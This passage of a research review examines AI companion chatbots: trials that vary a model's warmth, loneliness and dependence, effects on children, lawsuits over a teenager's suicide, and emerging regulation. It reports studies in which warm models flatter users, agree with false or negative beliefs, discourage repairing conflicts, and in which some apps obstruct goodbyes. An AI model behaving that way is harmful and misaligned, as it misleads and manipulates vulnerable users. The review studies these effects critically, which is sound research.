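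If displacement explains the survey results, a companion should encourage users to call their friends, and perhaps be less available when they could be seeing them. If selection explains the results, making the companion less appealing would take away users' relief without benefiting them. Each explanation could be true of different users, or of the same user in different years.

### A trial that could decide

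None of the studies randomly assigned some people a companion and then tracked their contact with others for a year. De Freitas notes that the main evidence on displacement lacks a comparison with people who don't use AI. The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't provide that comparison, because it gave everyone a model and varied how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was.

A better trial would recruit adults who want a companion chatbot but don't have one, since they resemble future users more than the paid volunteers in most experiments do. Researchers would randomly offer some a free subscription now and others the same subscription in a year. A third group could get a weekly call or daily texts from another participant, to compare the effects of spending that time with a chatbot and with a person.

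Researchers couldn't stop people in the waiting group from using ChatGPT as a companion, so they should compare people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do. This makes any effect look smaller but keeps the comparison fair.

Every month, participants would record how much of the previous day they had spent with other people, with the companion and in front of a screen. Phone prompts at random moments would ask how lonely they felt, so that the results didn't depend on catching people right after a chat. If companions displace other people, the companion group should first spend less time with people and later become lonelier than the waiting group. If the explanation is selection, the two groups should stay alike, even though the heaviest companion users are the loneliest.

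The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of d = 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.03, the size of the larger indirect effect in the Character.AI study, would take about 18,000 in each. A company with millions of users could run a trial that size. An academic team probably couldn't, but it could use a smaller trial to rule out the larger harms that critics fear.

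Researchers would need a separate trial for people who already use a companion chatbot, because they may have arranged their lives around it. Researchers could pay a random half of them to use it for no more than ten minutes a day for three months. If the chatbot had been displacing other people, those who cut back should spend more time with others. The first weeks would be hard to interpret, since someone who misses a companion may feel lonelier whether or not it helped them. Researchers would have to let anyone who became seriously distressed return to normal use at once, and still include them in the results.

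## What happens when a model is made less companionable?

Kirk and colleagues randomly varied a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, which critics of AI companions want companies to reduce. Their trial gives the best evidence so far on what people gain and lose when that behaviour is reduced.

### A dial for relationship-seeking

While a language model works out a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add partway through the calculation to push the reply in a chosen direction:

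steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

λ sets the strength of the push. At λ = +1 the model is at its warmest and most relationship-seeking. At λ = −1 researchers subtract the vector, and the model becomes cold and formal and avoids a relationship. At λ = 0 it behaves as its developer released it.

Kirk and colleagues found the vector using about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style, such as being treated like a close friend, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models hardly shifted.

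In the four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults, Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomized the subject, either personal and emotional matters or debates about UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

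### A month with warm and cold models

The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), and personal conversations with political ones. Differences are in points on 100-point scales, except for the two health scores, which are in standard deviations. Dashes mark comparisons that Kirk and colleagues do not discuss.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Personal compared with political |
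| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | – |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
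| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 | – |
| Emotional health | no clear difference | −0.06 |
| Social health | no clear difference | – |

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People grew a little bored with the warm models and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

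The health results count against both sides of the dispute. The measure of emotional health combined wellbeing, anxiety and depression, and the measure of social health combined loneliness and social connections. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a month of warmth did not meaningfully improve or harm it for the average person. For social health, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, which is consistent with at most a very small benefit.

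Warm models did make participants less sure that AI isn't conscious, though most still thought it isn't. The shift extended to AI systems in general. A single session had no such effect. This gives some support to Suleyman's fear that companionable systems will convince people that these systems have an inner life, though the shift was only about five points.

The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. Cooling a companion's tone may therefore change reliance little if people still discuss their marriages with it every evening. However, part of the subject's effect comes from how reliance was measured. Participants reported whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice, and a policy debate gives little occasion for either. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people given personal subjects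 ended up less dependent than those who could talk about anything. A later analysis of that trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it.

People who discussed personal matters also had slightly worse emotional health after the month than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the political group had improved while the personal group had stayed the same, so discussing personal matters may have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it. The comparison between trials is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

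### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing pull towards a game he enjoys less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in their participants. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model each day, and wanting by separation distress, based on one weekly question about feeling sad that the conversations were over.

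Liking and wanting rose together in 45.2% of people and fell together in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose but wanting did not. The remaining 23.0% wanted the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. The figure is easy to misread as one user in 23 becoming dependent. Suppose that 20.7% of people with cold models show the pattern and 25.0% of those with warm models do. These rates are illustrative, but they fit the published results:

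people per extra case = 1 / (0.250 − 0.207) ≈ 23

odds ratio = (0.250 / 0.750) / (0.207 / 0.793) ≈ 1.28

About one person in five shows the pattern even with a cold model, and warmth raises this to one in four. Among people who had both a warm model and personal conversations, an estimated one more person in 11 shows the pattern than among those who had neither.

The evidence for the 1-in-23 figure is fairly thin. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, for an increase only, and got p = 0.025. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. With around 800 people in each group, the true figure could be as high as one in 12, or warmth could make almost no difference.

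The pattern also falls far short of what clinicians or worried relatives would call emotional dependence. A person fits it if their liking trended even slightly down and their sadness even slightly up. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the model. Warm models also started out better liked, so liking had more room to fall.

Gausen (2025) describes the results as addiction-like in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for the UK's AI Security Institute. Kirk and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that larger doses usually deepen an addiction, whereas people resisted the most relationship-seeking model. They suspect that heavy use does harm mainly by crowding out better things.

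Other measures of wanting show the same pattern, though less strongly. At the end of the month, participants were told that the servers would shut down and that they could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. About 44% said goodbye. They had reported far more separation distress than those who left (66 against 36 points), so the question about sadness seems to measure something real. People were also about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, though this again compares separate trials to which participants were not randomly assigned.

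### How warm is too warm

Liking, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at moderate warmth, near λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost but not quite human. A model that gushes or claims a life story may put people off for a similar reason.

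Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for this behaviour. The median among those released in 2025 was about λ = 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39), part of the way to the peak. The peak's exact position is uncertain because Kirk and colleagues tested only five settings.

The curve complicates the advice to make companions less warm. If a company toned down an extremely effusive character from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5, users might become more attached to it because it would stop irritating them. To weaken attachment, the company would have to reduce the character's warmth well below the level people like best, which would presumably lower its ratings. A company that picks models by how people rate a single conversation will also overvalue warmth, because warmth appeals most in the first conversation.

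### Memory

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating how well the model seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points), but it didn't affect how much participants liked the model or their emotional or social health. Warmth also gave an impression of memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm version thought it was much more personalised than the others did.

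These results weaken the case for limiting memory to limit attachment, but they provide little evidence about companions with years of shared history, because the model worked from summaries of short chats over one month. The housebound woman whose companion is about to forget her would lose two years of conversations, and users may be hurt much more when a companion loses its memory than when it never had one.

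### What coldness costs

On a 100-point mood scale, people scored about 2.5 points higher after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one. This benefit was small and shrank over the month. Someone whose evenings are otherwise pleasant would hardly miss it.

Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at every other setting. Only people who chose to say goodbye answered this question, so the 15.8% is probably about 25 people. Still, people could easily feel rebuffed when they say goodbye and get a formal reply. The other cold setting, λ = −0.5, did not have this effect, so a company could make a model more reserved without making it rude.

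People may not want warmth from a chatbot that helps with a task. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tried versions of a chatbot that coached them to exercise, and they found the one without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying. The empathetic version expressed sympathy in every message, which made its replies long and less natural. Reactions varied widely, though, and one person described the empathetic version as almost a buddy.

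### What warmth costs in accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style makes a model less reliable. They took 3,667 chatbot replies, had a model rewrite them more warmly without changing the facts, and trained five language models on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the models questions about trivia, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

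Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the original models. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes the worse cases better than the typical one. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, so even 7.4 points is a lot. The paper gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one may reply that coughing is an interesting response.

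The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. People often tell companions they feel sad, so it is especially bad for a companion to become less accurate then.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. A company that makes its model more reserved therefore need not expect it to become less accurate. Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy. Better training methods might prevent these drops, for example by training models on the way good therapists disagree with their clients, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

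### Warmth and flattery

Warmth and flattery are hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ, which controls how relationship-seeking the model is, from −1.5 to 1.5, its score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) went from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects they attribute to relationship-seeking in their trial could therefore come from the model agreeing with users.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of agreement from that of tone by giving every version of a model the same instructions about tone. One version affirmed whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral and a third challenged the user. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal decisions with one of these versions for three weeks or used none of them.

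People with the affirming version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with others. People with the neutral version felt clearly better understood by other people than by the AI, while those with the affirming version felt almost equally understood by both. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single affirming conversation made participants expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them.

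This is the closest anyone has come to testing Turkle's claim that easy company makes people find each other too demanding, and it supports a mild version of it. The effect is small, social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three weeks is too short to show whether anyone goes on to neglect their friends. The result also suggests that agreement is the cause, and a companion can be affectionate without agreeing with everything.

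Flattery can also harm the user's friends and relatives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a flattering model. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise their point of view. Users still trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

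Letting users choose a style won't solve this. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% picked the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because of its advice.

### Whether people want human-like wording

Experiments on human-like cues outside companion apps give mixed answers. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds by asking a small language model whether a person or a thing is more likely to have said it:

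score = log [ P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ]

Cheng and colleagues scored text by how human it sounds, with "Hello!" above zero and a line of computer code below. Across more than 400,000 examples, including many in which people had chosen between two replies, the preferred replies sounded less human. People thought phrases such as "happy to help" wasted words and found it misleading for a chatbot to claim to imagine a feeling. The researchers then trained a model to sound less human, and it performed as well as before.

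By contrast, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that 76% of 1,100 people in ten countries wanted a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. The two results may differ because people were judging different things. Someone who wants a fact finds small talk a nuisance, but people in the ten-country study chatted for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. People may also like the idea of a human-like chatbot more than they like its replies.

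In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's human likeness for 2,400 people in six countries. People wrote more to the most human-like version (d = 0.25), but in a game they trusted it with no more points than they did the least human-like one. They also didn't see it as more conscious, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that one session does not change beliefs about consciousness. Brazilians became more inclined to see a human-like chatbot as a friend, while Japanese participants became less inclined to when it had a name, emojis and a casual manner without added warmth. These national differences are tentative, since each version had only about 100 participants per country, but they suggest that British results may not apply everywhere.

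Wording seems to matter more than a name or a picture. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* finds that naming a chatbot David did not by itself make it seem more human and that a photograph made little difference, but that adding a chatty tone to a chatbot with both clearly did (d = 0.41). Requiring companies to rename their characters would therefore achieve very little. A human-like voice may also matter less than one might expect. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people who used AI to diagnose their own symptoms heard either a human-like or a machine-like voice. They noticed the difference, but the AI changed their diagnoses and their confidence about equally with either voice. This is evidence about influence on a decision, and a voice could still matter for affection.

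### People with nobody else

Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of British adults, most of whom presumably had other people to talk to. Participants were paid, didn't choose their model, and used it for less than an hour a week. The model, an open one from 2024, was well behind the companions people use now. Someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night because they have no one else to talk to could gain more from its warmth, or be hurt more by it, and an average over 2,000 people would not show either effect.

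Everyone in the trial also had a model, so the trial can't show whether a warm or cold model was better than none. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave up AI. Their loneliness fell, and it fell further in those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. How much they normally used AI each day made no difference to the size of the drop. But they gave up AI for every purpose, and someone who asks a colleague about work emails instead of a chatbot is in a very different position from someone who gives up a chatbot that is her only company in the evening.

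Flattery may not harm isolated people more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it affected people with weak social networks no more than it affected other people. But they did not specifically recruit isolated people, and a general sample contains too few of them to settle the question.

This evidence gives the maker of the housebound woman's companion little reason to make it cold. A colder companion would take away a small lift in mood, which may matter more to her than to most people, and the trial found no health benefit from coldness to make up for that. There is a much stronger case for making the companion flatter her less, because she depends on it for information and advice as well as company, and she has few people around her who would notice if it told her something false.

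## Are children and teenagers a different case?

Nearly all the chatbot trials recruited adults, and most arguments for allowing attachment assume an adult who knows what a companion is and chooses it freely. Sorell and Draper's defence of autonomy, for instance, applies only to people with sound judgement. Someone could therefore accept the housebound woman's attachment to her companion and still want companies to discourage attachment in a 12-year-old.

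### Why age might matter

Children may be worse than adults at judging what has a mind, and so more likely to believe a companion that says it loves them. They are also still learning how to make friends, argue and make up, and a companion that never takes offence could give them less practice. Teenagers have weaker impulse control than adults, and De Freitas notes that their social sensitivity outpaces it, which could make a pleading companion especially hard to leave. A child also can't properly consent to a relationship whose terms a company sets and can change.

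Only the worry that children attribute minds to AI has much direct support from experiments. Surveys show that many teenagers find it hard to cut down on AI, but researchers rarely ask adults the same questions, so the surveys can't show that age is the reason. Few studies have tested how AI companions affect children's social skills.

Consent is mainly a moral question, although it depends partly on what children understand. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 71% thought chatbots might use what they typed to train the AI, but only 24% were sure. Even a child who knows this may not foresee what a company could do with everything the child has confided over years.

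### How many minors use companions

The most quoted figures come from an earlier Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to De Freitas, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. About a third of those who had tried one, or roughly a quarter of all the teenagers, had chosen it over a person for a serious conversation.

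These figures depend on a very broad definition of AI companions. The survey described them as digital friends or characters that people can talk to whenever they want. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the definition included ChatGPT and Claude as well as apps like Replika. A teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT for fun could easily have answered yes.

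Narrower questions give much lower figures. Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). The share of teenagers who rely on AI for company is probably much closer to these figures than to 72%.

*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 16% of children aged 11 and 12 regularly used AI companions, although most of these services set a minimum age of 13. The figure comes from a French survey of 970 people aged 11 to 17, conducted by YouGov in June 2026. The survey separated companions such as Character.AI from general-purpose chatbots, voice assistants and the AI built into social media. Parents may not know that their children use companions, since they underestimated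 how often children of this age used general-purpose AI.

Children who are struggling turn to AI more. In the 2026 American survey, 45% of young AI users who at least sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of the others. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) similarly finds that vulnerable children in Britain are more likely than other children to use chatbots for companionship.

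Yet few children prefer AI to people when they want to talk about their feelings. Of the American children, 56% said they would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among those who were often lonely, 14% said they would go first to a chatbot.

The results of a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors are far more alarming. More than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and didn't want to talk to real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Chinese children may differ from American ones, but the answers may also reflect a passing mood. A child can feel this way after a bad day at school and still have friends.

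### What children thought of a robot in a closet

The most detailed experiment on children's beliefs about a robot's mind predates today's chatbots. In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie spent 15 minutes with each child, during which it showed them an aquarium, chatted, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. 94% of the children hugged it.

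A researcher then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the researcher had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The researcher put it in anyway, and another researcher interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
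| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Robovie should have the right to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Nobody can own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Overall, 54% thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all the children thought it would be wrong to do this to a person, and none objected to doing it to a broom. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% wouldn't say either way. Most were willing to call it a friend but also accepted that somebody could buy and sell it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that such robots may come to form a new category, neither person nor thing.

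These results partly support the worry that children misjudge machines. Researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was. The children were therefore partly right to think there was an intelligence behind its behaviour, though they attributed it to the robot instead of the researchers. Language models can now hold such a conversation unaided, so the result is more relevant to real products than it was in 2012.

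The experiment also had no adult group. The 15-year-olds were less inclined to see Robovie as a being with a mind, but the 12-year-olds were no more sceptical than the 9-year-olds. This gives little support to a cut-off at 13, which many services use. People don't necessarily grow out of such beliefs, either. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis of posts by members of AIBO forums, presumably adults, in which 60% credited the robot dog with mental states.

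### Warm and transparent chatbots

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how a chatbot's wording affects young teenagers. They registered their study plan in advance and recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

One chatbot used a relational style, telling the student that it cared, was proud of them and would always be there to listen. The other used a transparent style, explaining that AI doesn't experience feelings and describing what many students go through. Both encouraged the student to talk to the group again.

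Among participants who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% still preferred the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. A company that let parents choose would therefore often provide the warmer, relational chatbot.

The adolescents also rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

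| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in the last row wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.082). This conclusion is doubtful because the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which did reach significance, and a direct comparison of the published averages would find a clear difference in both. The analysis adjusted for other variables such as age, which probably hid the effect. Adolescents do seem to find this form of transparency less helpful.

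Adolescents may have disliked the transparent chatbot's coldness rather than its honesty. It cited research and spoke about students in general, so it differed from the relational chatbot in much more than its statement about feelings. A chatbot could say "That sounds like a horrible day" without claiming to care. Testing a third conversation in this style would have shown whether adolescents object to the honesty or only to being lectured.

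Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Kim and colleagues regard this as a sign that the warm style appeals most to vulnerable adolescents. But the relational group's average anxiety score was 51.3, close to the national average of 50. The roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, at 44.9. The difference might therefore reflect how unusual this small group was as much as any vulnerability in the larger one.

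The adolescents in the study also read a conversation for only a few minutes, which is very different from having one every night. The study shows that wording changes how close adolescents feel to a chatbot they have just encountered, but it can't show that they would come to depend on it.

### Toys that talk back

Younger children are more likely to encounter AI in a toy. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that research on how they play with such toys is still limited. The available studies are small.

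In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three soft toys made by the company Curio. The children began by asking each toy its name, birthday and favourite colour, as they might ask a new classmate. One girl hugged a toy when it told them its favourite number. She was disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them whenever it liked.

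Then the conversations broke down. The toys forgot what the children had asked for, told them to use an app and kept talking unless someone said exactly "go to sleep". A boy who had tried several other phrases complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The title of UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes how the children's reactions changed. Some companion apps keep users talking by obstructing goodbyes, and the toy's clumsy design had much the same effect.

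The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of children up to age five, in which researchers filmed 14 children in London playing with Gabbo, an AI toy made by Curio. Children hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it. When a five-year-old said this, the toy replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines provided. When a three-year-old said they were sad, the toy misheard and said it was "a happy little bot".

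Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. She also says the affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination. Young children kiss teddy bears too, and a few minutes of filming can't show whether a child believes the toy loves them back.

The toys' failures probably limit attachment for now, since children lose patience with a toy that doesn't respond properly to what they say. But companies will fix these failures as speech recognition and language models improve, and a toy that responded well to a sad child would be both more comforting and easier to love. Rules that only require better conversation could therefore increase attachment. The Cambridge researchers also want limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and those limits would matter even if the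 toys worked perfectly.

### Self-control and longer-term effects

In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they wanted to, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction. Adults often say the same about their phones, so the figure doesn't establish that teenagers have less control over how much they use companions than their parents would have.

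Other surveys measure dependence on AI in general. Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) finds that 54% of teenagers worry about becoming too dependent on it. In the American survey, 20% of young AI users said it would be hard to go without it for a month. Among daily users, 42% said so. A child who relies on AI for help with algebra every evening could give the same answer as one who would miss it as a friend, so these figures don't isolate emotional attachment.

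Young people who use AI more also report feeling worse. Half of regular companion users in France had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. In the American survey, 54% of daily AI users were lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. The loneliness may have come first, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. The difference in happiness was small, at 7.9 out of 10 for daily users and 8.5 for children who never used AI.

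Studies that follow users over time have mostly involved adults, including the year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. The closest evidence on social development is *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted loneliness. But feeling supported also directly predicted less loneliness at one stage.

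Chatbots may have comforted shy students while letting them avoid the situations they feared, or students who were becoming more anxious may have sought out chatbots. The researchers tried a model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, but it didn't produce a usable result. The students were also no longer children, so the study provides little evidence about someone who starts using a companion at 11.

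### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious concern is that a companion could contribute to a child's death. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem like real people and to keep children hooked. She also alleged that the characters had drawn her son into sexual conversations and that the app had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide.

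In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided whether the app had caused or contributed to the death.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI is among several companies facing similar lawsuits over teenagers' use of their chatbots. Kim and colleagues note that in the best-known cases the chatbots used intimate and highly affirming language, and sometimes agreed with the user's negative thoughts. That agreement is particularly dangerous because a person in despair needs someone to question their beliefs about themselves.

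Character.AI first introduced a more restrictive model for under-18s and messages directing users to a suicide helpline. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It reduced their chat time gradually, starting with a limit of two hours a day, and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. The company has filed for bankruptcy protection, so a new owner may eventually decide whether to keep this policy.

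These cases show that a companion can fail a child in extreme distress, with the gravest possible stakes. They can't show how often companions cause such harm, because some teenagers who use them would have died by suicide anyway. Suppose that two million teenagers use a companion and that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Even if the companion had no effect at all, the expected number of deaths among its users would be:

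2,000,000 × 5 / 100,000 = 100 a year

The figures are invented, but real estimates face the same problem. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know whether teenagers who use companions die more often than similar teenagers who don't. Lawsuits don't provide that comparison, and they may also miss deaths in which the family never saw the conversations. Companions might prevent some deaths too. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves, though people can't know for certain what they would otherwise have done.

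Companies can act on the clearest risks before they know how common harm is. Having a chatbot stop role-playing and direct a suicidal teenager to human help hardly affects other users. Barring all minors from AI companions would take away something many of them value, so the case for it depends much more on how common harm is and whether milder safeguards would prevent it.

Researchers could learn more from Character.AI's own ban, which took companions away from 17-year-olds but not from 18-year-olds, who are otherwise very similar. If the company shared its data under strict privacy rules, researchers could compare the two groups' loneliness, time with friends and hospital visits for self-harm before and after November 2025. However, 17-year-olds who lied about their age would blur the comparison.

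### What exclusion would cost

Common Sense Media advises against companions for anyone under 18. *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) says the organization's research is clear on this, but its surveys can't establish that companions are unsafe for all minors. Michael Robb, who worked on the 2025 survey, allows in NPR's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) that companions designed for teenagers' wellbeing might be different, but he isn't confident that today's companies have that in mind.

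In the 2026 American survey, 40% of young AI users had practised conversations or social skills with AI. The figure was 47% among those who found it hard to make friends. A boy who is afraid to ask a classmate to the cinema can try out the words without anyone laughing at him. We do not know whether this makes him more likely to ask. Practising with a companion that always agrees may leave him unprepared for a refusal, and he would probably learn more from one that sometimes said no.

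Teenagers also confide in chatbots about things they find hard to tell professionals. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries, 51% found chatbots easy to talk to about their mental health or private problems, compared with 37% for psychologists, 61% for parents and 68% for friends (Reuters, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 2026). Most young people therefore have someone easier to talk to than a chatbot, but a teenager whose parents are the problem may not.

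*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, argues that banning chatbots for all minors would cut them off from useful tools. It favors letting parents set time limits and privacy settings, and requiring companies to deal with conversations about suicide. It also objects that checking every user's age would make adults hand over personal information. These objections to a general ban are reasonable, but they are weaker against a ban that covers only romantic or companion characters and leaves teenagers free to ask an assistant for advice.

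Parental controls have a serious weakness of their own. A gay teenager who hasn't told his family may want to talk to a chatbot because his parents can't listen in. If they can read his conversations, he may lose the one place he feels able to speak, or his family may learn his secret before he is ready. Controls that limit time and content without revealing what he writes would protect him better. Parents also need help using them. In the French survey, only 32% felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of AI.

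Companies could reduce the risks for teenagers without stopping their chatbots from talking about feelings. For example, the chatbots could more often tell teenagers where to get mental health support. Among the American children who had talked to AI about their feelings, only 39% said a chatbot had ever done this. Some of the others presumably didn't need support, but even among those who were often or sometimes lonely, the figure was 48%.

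## What laws and developers now require

Three American states and China have rules in force specifically for AI companions. Nine more states will have them in force in 2027, and the European Commission has proposed rules for the European Union. Some of these rules require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine. Others forbid manipulation, restrict what a companion remembers or keep children away from certain companions.

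### Where companion laws apply

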